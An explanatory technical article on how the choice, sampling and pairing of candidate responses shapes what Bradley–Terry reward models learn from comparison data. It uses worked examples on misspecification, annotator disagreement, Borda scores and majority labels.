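# How the implicit base measure over possible responses shapes what reward models learn

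## Reward models, comparison data and base measures

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to a language model's response. Developers fit it to comparisons in which a person or another AI system reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Any set of comparisons covers a tiny part of what the language model could write, so what the reward model learns depends on which responses are in the set and how often they appear. Developers usually don't choose these frequencies directly. They follow from which model wrote the responses, how the developers sampled from it and how they paired the results. The resulting weighting acts as a base measure over possible responses. It affects which of the reward model's errors count in the fit and, where annotators disagree, which response gets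 the highest score.

### From comparisons to scores

A prompt is the text that a language model receives, either a single question or a whole conversation so far. A response is the text it writes back. The model assigns a probability to every possible string, and two responses sampled for the same prompt usually differ. Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

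Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the field relies on comparisons because people recognise good behaviour far more easily than they can spell it out in rules. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described an influential version of the procedure, used to produce OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and the reward model's training data covered some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, and when the team shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data. They then processed each prompt's pairs together and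 divided the loss by the number of pairs, so a pair from a nine-way ranking carries a sixth of the weight of a pair from a four-way ranking. The team adopted this rule, which affects how much each comparison counts, to save computation and prevent overfitting.

To turn comparisons into scores one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that one response beats another a logistic function of the difference in their scores. For a prompt $x$, responses $y$ and $y'$, and a reward function $r$,

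$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The difference between two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks the first over the second. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88% and a lead of 4 gives it 98%.

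Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $y^+$ is the winner and $y^-$ the loser of each comparison, developers minimise the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

A comparison in which the winner already leads by 2 adds 0.13 to this sum. One in which the winner trails by 2 adds 2.13, and its gradient with respect to the scores is about seven times as large. A pair that occurs a hundred times contributes a hundred terms. If annotators split 73 to 27 on that pair, those terms alone would have the smallest total when the majority's choice scored about 1 higher. Splits like that are ordinary. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

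The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt, $f(x)$, imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy in the usual form of training. Because comparisons pair responses to the same prompt, the data leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. If an answer to a tax question scores 3 and a poem scores 1, the difference is therefore no evidence that the tax answer is better.

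Developers who want reward scores to have a fixed zero must choose a convention for setting it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by one constant so that demonstrations written by their labellers averaged zero. Other teams shift the scores so that the responses in the dataset average zero. Both conventions depend on a particular collection of responses, and a different collection would move the zero. This is harmless because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any comparison.

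### What a base measure is

A base measure is the weighting over possible responses used to compute frequencies, averages and densities, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. The mean score under a weighting $\mu$ is $\sum_y \mu(y)\, r(x,y)$, so changing $\mu$ can change the mean even if every score stays the same. A density is the ratio $p(y)/\mu(y)$, which measures how common a response is under $p$ relative to the base.

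Reward scores can themselves be densities of this kind. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) considers data in which one generator produces all the winning responses and another independently produces all the losing ones. Such data fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the score is $\log\big(p_+(y \mid x)/p_-(y \mid x)\big)$, the log ratio of the winning generator's probability to the losing generator's. The losing generator is then the base measure, and changing it changes the scores of the same responses even when the winning generator stays the same.

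Equal weighting, the obvious way to avoid favouring any response, gives different results depending on whether each string or each meaning counts as one response. For example, a traveller who asks what to do about a cancelled flight has two good answers available, to take the refund or to rebook. If the refund answer has nine common phrasings and the rebooking answer has one, equal weighting over strings gives the refund 90% of the weight, while equal weighting over meanings gives it 50%.

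A third option is to measure volume in an embedding space, which represents each text as a list of numbers and places similar texts close together. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, weight each response by the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the set. In a toy version, the space is a line from 0 to 1, with the nine refund phrasings at 0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 0.08, and the rebooking answer at 0.60. The border between the two groups falls at 0.34, so the refund phrasings together get 34% of the weight. If the line ran from 0 to 2 and the responses stayed in the same places, they would get 17%.

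| What counts equally | Refund | Rebook |
|---|---|---|
| Each string | 90% | 10% |
| Each meaning | 50% | 50% |
| Each unit of length, on a line from 0 to 1 | 34% | 66% |
| Each unit of length, on a line from 0 to 2 | 17% | 83% |

The last two rows differ only in the size of the space, which someone has to choose. Procaccia and colleagues used the unit cube in the embedding space for their experiment, and they report similar results for other choices.

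Language models split probability between phrasings in this way. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. When the options were "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 put more probability on the correct answer. When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", it put more on "Canada", because the rarer string holds only a small part of the probability that belongs to the concept. They corrected for this by dividing each answer's probability by the probability of the same string after a generic lead-in without the question, which amounts to changing the base measure. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the right continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%.

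The more direct fix is to group the strings by meaning. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives each answer a set of synonyms and defines the competition between strings as the probability that goes to those synonyms instead of the listed answer. It also shows that competition cannot change the model's choice if all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two listed answers. The problem persists in newer models. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, a 2026 paper on probability-based evaluation, still takes precautions against it, mainly by formatting prompts consistently.

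The same difficulty arose in probability theory in the nineteenth century. Joseph Bertrand, in a passage translated in Futility Closet's *Bertrand's Paradox* (2017), asked for the chance that a random number between 0 and 100 exceeds 50. The answer is 1/2 if one chooses the number uniformly, but 3/4 if one chooses its square uniformly between 0 and 10,000, because the square then only has to exceed 2,500. In his better-known puzzle, an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and he asked how likely a randomly drawn chord is to be longer than one of the triangle's sides. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on whether one spreads the chords evenly by distance from the centre, by angle at the circumference, or by the position of their midpoints over the disc. Bertrand called the question ill-posed. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, replied that because the question leaves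 the circle's size and position open, its answer must not depend on them, and that only 1/2 meets this condition. He and a colleague tossed broom straws at a circle on the floor, and 128 hits matched the predicted distribution of lengths. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, showed that the same symmetries yield all three answers, depending on how the chord is picked. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, objects that tossing straws is only one way to pick a chord, and that nobody can treat cases on a continuum as equally likely until someone supplies a measure. Jaynes conceded that he could not apply his method unambiguously to every problem of this type. So "uniform" has no definite meaning until someone fixes a description of the cases, or at least fixes which changes of description should make no difference.

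Jaynes's method suggests a useful question for reward modelling: which changes to the set of responses should not affect the result? If adding paraphrases should not affect it, the base measure cannot be a count of strings. Ignoring added paraphrases is reasonable for factual advice, but a poor choice when annotators are also judging the wording, as with a condolence letter, because two phrasings of the same thought may deserve quite different scores.

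### Four distributions that are easy to confuse

The phrase "the data distribution" can refer to several weightings over responses, which enter the process at different points.

- The candidate distribution is the one from which developers draw single responses before pairing them, and it enters when they collect data.
- The comparison distribution is how often the data contain each unordered pair of responses, whichever response won, and it enters in the logistic loss.
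- The target distribution is the distribution of responses on which developers will use or test the reward model, and it enters once the fit is complete.
- The reference policy is the fixed policy that training penalises the new policy for moving away from, and it enters when developers optimise the language model against the reward.

The same candidate responses can produce different comparison distributions, depending on which pairs a developer labels. In the flight example, the ten strings form 45 pairs. In 36 of them both responses recommend the refund, and the other 9 compare a refund with a rebooking. A developer who labels every pair once therefore uses 80% of the labels on differences in wording. Another developer could label only the 9 mixed pairs.

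For InstructGPT, most candidates came from supervised policies (models fine-tuned on human demonstrations), and some from policies already trained against a reward model. Ranking several candidates at once determined the comparison distribution. During the final training, the target was whatever the policy produced as it changed, and the reference policy was the supervised model from which that training started.

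Two of the four sometimes coincide, as in the standard recipe for Direct Preference Optimization, a method that fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The recipe draws the candidates from the reference policy, which also appears in the loss. Developers who reuse a public dataset may not have the model that wrote the responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues fit a substitute reference policy to the winning responses, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

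### Covariate shift and misspecification

Covariate shift is a change in how often inputs occur while the rule that labels them stays the same. For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses and the label is the annotator's choice. If training makes a policy's responses longer, annotators would still judge any particular pair as before, but long responses would appear far more often than they did in the comparisons. The labelling rule can also change, which is a separate problem. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same pair could therefore get a different label in the evaluation, and reweighting the old comparisons would not correct for this.

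A reward model is misspecified when no reward function in the fitted class reproduces the true preference probabilities. The class may be too narrow, as when the model can score only length but annotators care about accuracy. Disagreement among annotators can also cause misspecification, even when the model can assign any score to each response. Suppose half the annotators give three responses scores of 2, 0 and −2, while the other half are indifferent and choose by coin toss. Each half follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Together they choose the first response over the second 69% of the time, and the second over the third equally often. Scores that match both figures imply that the first beats the third 83% of the time, but the annotators actually choose it 74% of the time.

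If the class contains the right reward function and data are unlimited, the fit recovers the true probabilities for essentially every pair that the comparisons cover, regardless of how often each pair occurs. Under misspecification, the fit is a compromise, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that the comparison distribution determines how much each pair's error counts. For the three responses above, the fit puts the first response 1.60 points ahead of the third when the data contain only neighbouring pairs, but about 1.05 ahead when almost all comparisons are directly between the first and the third, with the same annotators and opinions.

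## When the sampled responses change the learned reward

Pukdee and colleagues explain shifts like the one from 1.60 to 1.05 by splitting the logistic loss into two parts. The first measures how much the annotators disagree, which no reward function can change. The second is a weighted average of the reward model's errors.

### Splitting the loss

Take a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y$ and $y'$. Let $p$ be the true chance that an annotator picks $y$, and let $q = \sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$ be the chance that the reward model predicts. A share $p$ of the comparisons between them costs $-\log q$ each, and the rest cost $-\log(1-q)$ each. Adding and subtracting $p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$ turns the average cost into

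$$\underbrace{-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)}_{H(p)}\;+\;\underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The term $H(p)$ is the entropy of the annotators' choice. It is largest when they split evenly and zero when they all agree. The term $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted probability lies from the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q=p$. Averaging over all pairs, with the comparison distribution $C$ as the weighting, gives

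$$\text{average loss}=\mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H(p)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{C}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big].$$

Only the KL term of the loss depends on the reward function. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer one response and the reward model predicts 50%. The entropy is 0.58 and the KL divergence is 0.11. A perfect model would reduce the divergence to zero, but its loss would still be 0.58. So a lower loss on one dataset than on another doesn't show that the model is more accurate there, because the annotators may have agreed more.

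The slope of a pair's divergence with respect to the score gap is $q-p$. Each pair therefore pushes the fit toward its true probability with a strength equal to its frequency times its current error. If no reward function can match every pair's true probability, the fit settles where these pushes balance, so changing the frequencies changes the fit.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this account on synthetic comparisons among 16 items. They used one set of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model could reproduce exactly and an altered set that no scores could reproduce but that had the same best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the original preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with the altered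 ones. Even the best-fitting scores give the wrong probabilities for some pairs in the altered set, so more data could not eliminate the error.

### When the comparison distribution drops out

If the reward model is correctly specified, some reward function in the class makes every divergence zero, so the weighting does not affect the learned reward. To rely on this, a developer also needs ample data and comparisons that connect all the responses of interest.

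A chain of comparisons can connect two responses that nobody has compared directly. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C 88% of the time. Without a chain, the data can't determine how two responses compare. In the flight example, if a developer labels only the 36 pairs of refund phrasings, any score for the rebooking answer fits the data equally well. A neural network will still produce a score for it, which depends on the features that the answers share and on how training went.

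With limited data, a weak connection causes trouble too. Pukdee and colleagues measure the strength of the connection by

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{C}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{Q}(f-g)},$$

where $f$ and $g$ range over the reward functions in the class, $\Delta f$ is the score gap that $f$ gives to a pair, and $Q$ is the target distribution. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, two reward functions can agree on almost every pair in the data and still disagree widely about the responses on which the developer will use them. The upper bound that Pukdee and colleagues prove for the error in the score gaps is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

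In one experiment, the true reward stayed fixed while the generator of losing responses varied from one that produced mostly bad responses to one that produced mostly good ones. With unlimited data, every version would have led to the same scores. With limited data, both extremes gave low connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

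They also fitted simple linear reward models to 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, with labels from another reward model. "Margin" in the table is the typical size of the gap between learned scores.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
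| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety comparisons, which are weakly connected to general instructions. SHP did better than both despite its smaller margins. The four datasets also differ in their prompts and annotators, so these results are consistent with the theory but don't isolate the effect of connectivity.

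A shortage of data most affects the estimates for rare responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an upper bound on the error in a response's estimated win rate. When the rarest candidate's share is small, the bound's leading term grows in inverse proportion to that share. If the share halves, keeping the term the same size takes about four times as many annotators. More labels solve this problem, but they won't help if the reward model cannot represent the preferences.

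### A reward model that can only score length

Suppose annotators most prefer responses of 500 words, and a response of $L$ hundred words has true reward $-(L-5)^2/4$. The reward model, however, can only fit a slope $s$, with $r=sL$.

If the data compare only lengths 2 and 4, the true rewards are −2.25 and −0.25. The longer response has a reward 2 higher, so it is preferred 88% of the time. The model's reward gap for this pair is $2s$, so a slope of +1 fits perfectly. If the data compare only lengths 6 and 8, the true rewards are reversed and a slope of −1 fits perfectly.

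When the data contain both kinds of pair, the model has to predict a single probability that the longer response wins, because the lengths differ by 2 in both. The best prediction is the average frequency. If 75% of the comparisons are between 2 and 4, that is $0.75\times0.881+0.25\times0.119=0.690$. The corresponding log odds are 0.80, and dividing by the length difference of 2 gives a slope of 0.40.

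| Pairs in the data | Longer response wins | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| All 2 v 4 | 88% | +1.00 |
| 75% 2 v 4, 25% 6 v 8 | 69% | +0.40 |
| 50% 2 v 4, 50% 6 v 8 | 50% | 0 |
| All 6 v 8 | 12% | −1.00 |

Every row describes the same annotators, who all share the same preferences. With the 75/25 mix, the divergence is 0.10 on the short pairs and 0.71 on the long ones. The fit leaves a large error on the long pairs because they are rare. If a developer then trains a policy on the reward with a slope of +0.40, responses will keep getting longer past 500 words, because the reward keeps rising with length.

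A model that can also use $L^2$ recovers the correct formula, $2.5L-0.25L^2$ plus a constant, as long as the data contain both kinds of pair, in any proportion. If the data contain only 2 v 4 pairs, infinitely many combinations of the two coefficients fit perfectly, including the slope of +1 with no $L^2$ term.

Real reward models can represent far more than length, but the example still applies whenever the model class cannot represent something annotators care about, or when training finds only simple functions.

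### Disagreement and the Borda score

When disagreement among annotators is the only source of misspecification, the candidate distribution affects the ranking in a precise way. Suppose a developer draws both responses in each pair independently from a candidate distribution $\mu$, and let $P(y\succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. The pushes on the score of $y$ from all its opponents add up to

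$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)}\;\propto\;\mu(y)\sum_z\mu(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\Big].$$

At the best fit this derivative is zero. Dividing by $\mu(y)$ leaves

$$B(y)\;=\;\sum_z\mu(z)\,P(y\succ z)\;=\;\sum_z\mu(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

$B(y)$ is the Borda score, the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to a response drawn at random from the candidate distribution. If that response is $y$ itself, it counts as half a win. At the best fit, then, every response has the same average win rate in the model as in the data, even if the model's win rates against individual responses are wrong.

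The function $f(t)=\sum_z\mu(z)\,\sigma(t-r(z))$ is the average win rate that the model would predict for a response with score $t$. It always increases with $t$ and is the same for every response. Since $B(y)=f(r(y))$, the learned reward and the Borda score rank responses in the same order.

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 worked out how to rate players in a chess tournament. There, it means that a player's total points equal the total that the ratings predict. Bradley and Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, as *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* recounts. Early versions assumed that preferences really followed the model. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the link to Borda's voting rule in nearly its present form.

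Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to reward models. They assume that developers sample pairs uniformly, have unlimited data and place no restriction on the scores. They treat disagreement between people as one case of hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is not included in the reward model's input. The HH-RLHF dataset is another case. Raters judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in another, so the same person could give opposite answers about the same pair. Combining the two parts creates disagreement even if all the raters share the same values.

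The identity assumes that scores are unrestricted. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), a reward that is linear in fixed features cannot implement the Borda rule in general. The identity therefore describes only the effect of disagreement, and restricting the class of rewards adds other errors.

### Three topics and three possible winners

Suppose people ask for a short description of a city, and every response focuses on romance, art or food. Suppose also that 40% of annotators rank the topics romance, art, food. Another 30% rank them food, romance, art, and the other 30% rank them art, food, romance. Romance then beats art 70% to 30%, art beats food by the same margin, and food beats romance 60% to 40%.

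| | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Borda score, equal shares | Borda score, half food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | **0.533** | 0.500 |
| Art | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.500 | **0.550** |
| Food | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.475 |

When each topic supplies a third of the candidates, romance has the highest score. When food supplies half and the others a quarter each, art leads, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. Art does well against food and romance does badly against it, so adding food responses helps art. If the other two topics keep equal shares, art takes the lead once food exceeds 40% of the candidates. Food can also come first, if romance supplies more than 60%. In an experiment on descriptions of Paris, Procaccia and colleagues shifted the shares in this way by duplicating topics.

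Later training can magnify the small differences in the table. Solving the identity for the rewards puts romance 0.27 and art 0.13 above food when the three topics have equal shares of the candidates, and romance 0.10 and art 0.30 above food when half the candidates are about food. The standard form of policy training multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by an exponential of the reward. Suppose the reference policy covers the three topics equally and the exponent is 10 times the reward. The trained policy then writes about romance 75% of the time if the reward was learned from equal shares, and about art 85% of the time if half the candidates were about food.

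If the developer chooses which pairs to label instead of drawing both responses independently, the learned reward may no longer follow the Borda ranking. Suppose annotators compare only romance with art and art with food. The fitted model ranks romance first and food last, with a reward gap of 1.69 between them, although 60% of annotators prefer food to romance. If the omitted comparison is romance with art instead, art ranks first, and if it is art with food, food ranks first. In all three cases the model fits every recorded comparison perfectly, so the developer can't detect the problem from the training loss.

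Not every disagreement has this effect. Subtracting one Borda score from another gives

$$B(y)-B(y')=\sum_z\mu(z)\big[P(y\succ z)-P(y'\succ z)\big].$$

If $y$ does at least as well as $y'$ against every opponent, the terms in the brackets are never negative and no choice of $\mu$ can rank $y'$ above $y$. The order can change only if $y$ does better against some opponents and $y'$ does better against others, as happens when romance and art are compared with food. Mixing annotators who gave scores of 2, 0 and −2 with others who tossed a coin produced no such conflict. Their disagreement made the size of the score gaps depend on the data but did not change the order.

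*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example of a stable ranking that many people would find odd. A third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. The medium summary gets the highest Borda score although its average reward across users is the lowest. It beats each of the others 50.3% to 49.7%, and the long and short ones tie, so the medium summary stays first under any mix of candidates.

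### Why more data do not remove the dependence

The three-topic calculation uses exact preference shares, so it describes the case of unlimited data. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, that if the best Bradley–Terry fit under one candidate distribution gets any pair wrong, another distribution over the same responses leads to different scores.

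The proof uses the identity twice. Suppose the fit under $\mu$ predicts the wrong probability for $y$ against $y'$. By the identity, it still predicts the right average win rate for $y$, so its errors against different opponents cancel. If we halve the weight of every response except $y'$ and give the freed weight to $y'$, the error against $y'$ counts for more and the errors no longer cancel. The old scores therefore violate the identity under the new distribution and can't be the best fit there. Munos and colleagues respond by replacing the reward with a model that takes both responses as input.

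*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to reductions in the weight other than one half. In its example, annotators prefer B to A 90% of the time and C to A 67% of the time, but split evenly between B and C. Equal scores for B and C would fit the even split, but a higher score for B would fit the results against A. If 90% of the comparisons are between A and B, and the rest are divided equally between the other two pairs, the fitted score for B is 0.62 higher than the score for C. If 90% are between B and C, the difference shrinks to 0.03. Equal scores reproduce an even split exactly, so the conflict arises only when the split is inconsistent with how the two responses fare against others. The paper therefore overstates the problem when it describes near-even splits as something that Bradley–Terry models cannot capture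 perfectly and counts about 17% of the pairs in the UltraFeedback data as having equal scores.

Shirali and colleagues make the same point about Direct Preference Optimization, and add that it extends to reward models. They stress that the dependence persists even with infinite data and complete coverage of the responses. In their example, two equally large groups of users assign three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4 in one group and 3, 9 and 4 in the other. The first two responses make up equal shares of the candidates. Raising the third response's share from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher. Such a small change is enough because annotators who compare the first two directly split almost evenly, 49.8% to 50.2%, so a slight difference in how they fare against the third response decides the order.

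Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in survey data. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers used the answers to estimate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. With equal weight on the four options, the third had the highest Borda score. Moving a fifth of the weight between options gave a different option the highest score. The average reward across users, which doesn't depend on the weights, was highest for the fourth option.

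They report similar discrepancies for other Pew questions. The survey shows that real opinions can be divided in a way that makes the ranking unstable. It can't show how often this happens for responses from a language model, because the options were survey answers, the team selected the question, and the preferences between options were inferred from a model of choice. Estimating how common the effect is would require repeated labels on the same pairs of responses, which developers seldom buy.

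### How far majority labels limit the dependence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model and then trains a policy against it. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice even though the Borda rule violates basic principles of majority voting. Their defence of RLHF starts from the scarcity of repeated labels.

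*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates such a violation with five people choosing a colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each alternative. But red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so the Borda rule picks red. This result, too, depends on the mix of candidates, because blue has the highest Borda score if green makes up less than 20% of them. Adding green candidates can therefore change the winner from blue to red, even though green is nobody's favourite.

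Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one labeller compares each pair of responses to a prompt, on the grounds that a second label would double the cost. They allow different people to label different pairs, and they allow the labels to form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Every recorded preference is then 0 or 1. Under this assumption they prove two results about the fitted rewards:

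- If the data contain a Condorcet winner, it receives the highest reward.
- If the labels on all the pairs fit a single ranking, the rewards follow that ranking.

With one label per pair, a response's Borda score amounts to its number of wins. A Condorcet winner among $n$ responses therefore has the highest score, because it wins all $n-1$ of its comparisons, while every other response loses to it and so wins at most $n-2$.

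Labels of this kind also keep the Borda ranking the same when the candidate shares change, which Xiao and colleagues don't consider. If the labels fit a single ranking, a higher response beats everything that a lower one beats, as well as the lower one itself. The terms in the brackets are then zero or positive, so the order stays the same for any $\mu$ that includes both responses. A Condorcet winner likewise stays on top under any $\mu$. The sizes of the gaps between scores remain arbitrary, because when one response always wins, the loss keeps falling as its score rises, and only a penalty on large scores or an early end to training limits the score. Siththaranjan and colleagues include such a penalty in their analysis so that a best fit always exists.

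However, the protection applies to the recorded labels, and a single label doesn't reliably show what most annotators think. Suppose a different annotator labels each of the three pairs of topics. The chance that romance wins both its comparisons is $0.7\times0.4=28\%$. For art the chance is 21% and for food 18%, and in the remaining 33% of cases the labels form a cycle. The fitted reward will reproduce whichever outcome occurs. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, as the InstructGPT contractors did, the labels can't form a cycle, and the result about rankings guarantees that the fitted reward agrees with that person.

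A reward model also learns from thousands of prompts, many of them similar and labelled by different people. A network that gives similar scores to similar responses can't fit each label separately, so it averages over them. Disagreement that single labels don't show within a prompt therefore reappears across prompts. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes each response's score can be set independently. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the good behaviour of single-label data "largely incidental", a by-product of the limit on cost.

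They propose that developers who collect several labels per pair replace those labels with the majority's choice before fitting. The reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the colour example, blue would win whatever the share of green. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects already take a majority vote to remove noise.

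Majority labels can't resolve a cycle, though. Each of the three topics beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three tie when they have equal shares. When food makes up half of the candidates, the scores computed from majority labels are 0.375 for romance, 0.625 for art and 0.500 for food. Art now leads by 0.125, compared with 0.050 under the original labels. Any cycle guarantees some dependence on the candidates. If almost all the candidates are copies of two responses, the Borda order of those two follows the direct majority between them. A ranking that held for every candidate distribution would therefore have to agree with every majority, which is impossible when the majorities form a cycle.

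How often cycles occur is harder to say. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that, even with three labellers, the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) draws on the same work to call reward-based alignment statistically fragile. Such results depend on assumptions about how people's rankings arise. Also, a cycle among poor responses does little harm under majority labels if another response beats them all.

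Taking the majority also means the score gaps no longer reflect how divided people were, because a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same label. A developer who wants the policy to sometimes give a minority's preferred answer needs that information. Xiao and colleagues also discuss this goal, using the example of a 60/40 split, where the model would give one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%.

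Majority labels also don't help a reward model that is too simple. In the length example, the majority prefers length 4 to length 2 and length 6 to length 8. Using majority labels changes the fitted slope from +0.40 to +0.55 with the 75/25 mix and leaves it at 0 with the 50/50 mix.

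## Who decides which responses are compared, and what each choice does

In the length example, a 75/25 mix of short and long pairs determined the fitted slope. In real projects, several people usually decide parts of the mix, often to save money or time, and perhaps no one checks the combined effect.

### The decisions and who makes them

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
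| Prompts | Users, annotators, and the team that selects among their requests | Which situations the reward model learns about |
| Generating models | The team that collects the data | Which responses can appear at all |
| Temperature, length limits, selection among samples | The engineer who runs the generation | How varied and how good the candidates are |
| Pairing | The designer of the labelling task | How often each pair occurs |
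| Ties and weak preferences | The dataset's publisher or a later user | Whether near-equal responses count |
| Filtering, deduplication, mixing of datasets | The team that trains the reward model | The final weight of each source |
| Starting model | The same team | Scores where the comparisons give little guidance |

Temperature sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. The sampler raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model recommends a refund 90% of the time and rebooking 10% of the time, and treat that choice as a single step. At $T=1$, 18% of independently drawn pairs contain one answer of each kind. At $T=0.5$ only 2.4% do, and at $T=2$ 37.5% do. An engineer who lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5 to get cleaner text removes most of the comparisons between the two recommendations.

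A length limit can remove a whole class of comparisons. If a team in the length example discarded every response over 500 words, no comparison between a 600-word response and an 800-word one would remain. The reward model would learn a slope of +1, and nothing in the data would contradict it.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI customers supplied most of the prompts through a test interface. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 from any one user, which limited the influence of heavy users. They also asked labellers to skip unclear tasks. Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the reward model's prompts, and summarisation 4.2%.

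*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant and is the source of the HH-RLHF data. Crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful response in the helpfulness part, while in the red-teaming part they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Three classes of model wrote the responses.

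| Source of responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, trained to act as if it had a prompt with examples of good behaviour | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several samples (usually 16), according to an earlier reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The helpfulness and red-teaming data have very different candidate distributions. The initial model produced 37% of the helpfulness comparisons but 95% of the red-teaming ones. The best of 16 samples falls, on average, at the 94th percentile of the earlier reward model's ranking, so much of the helpfulness data compares responses that already scored well.

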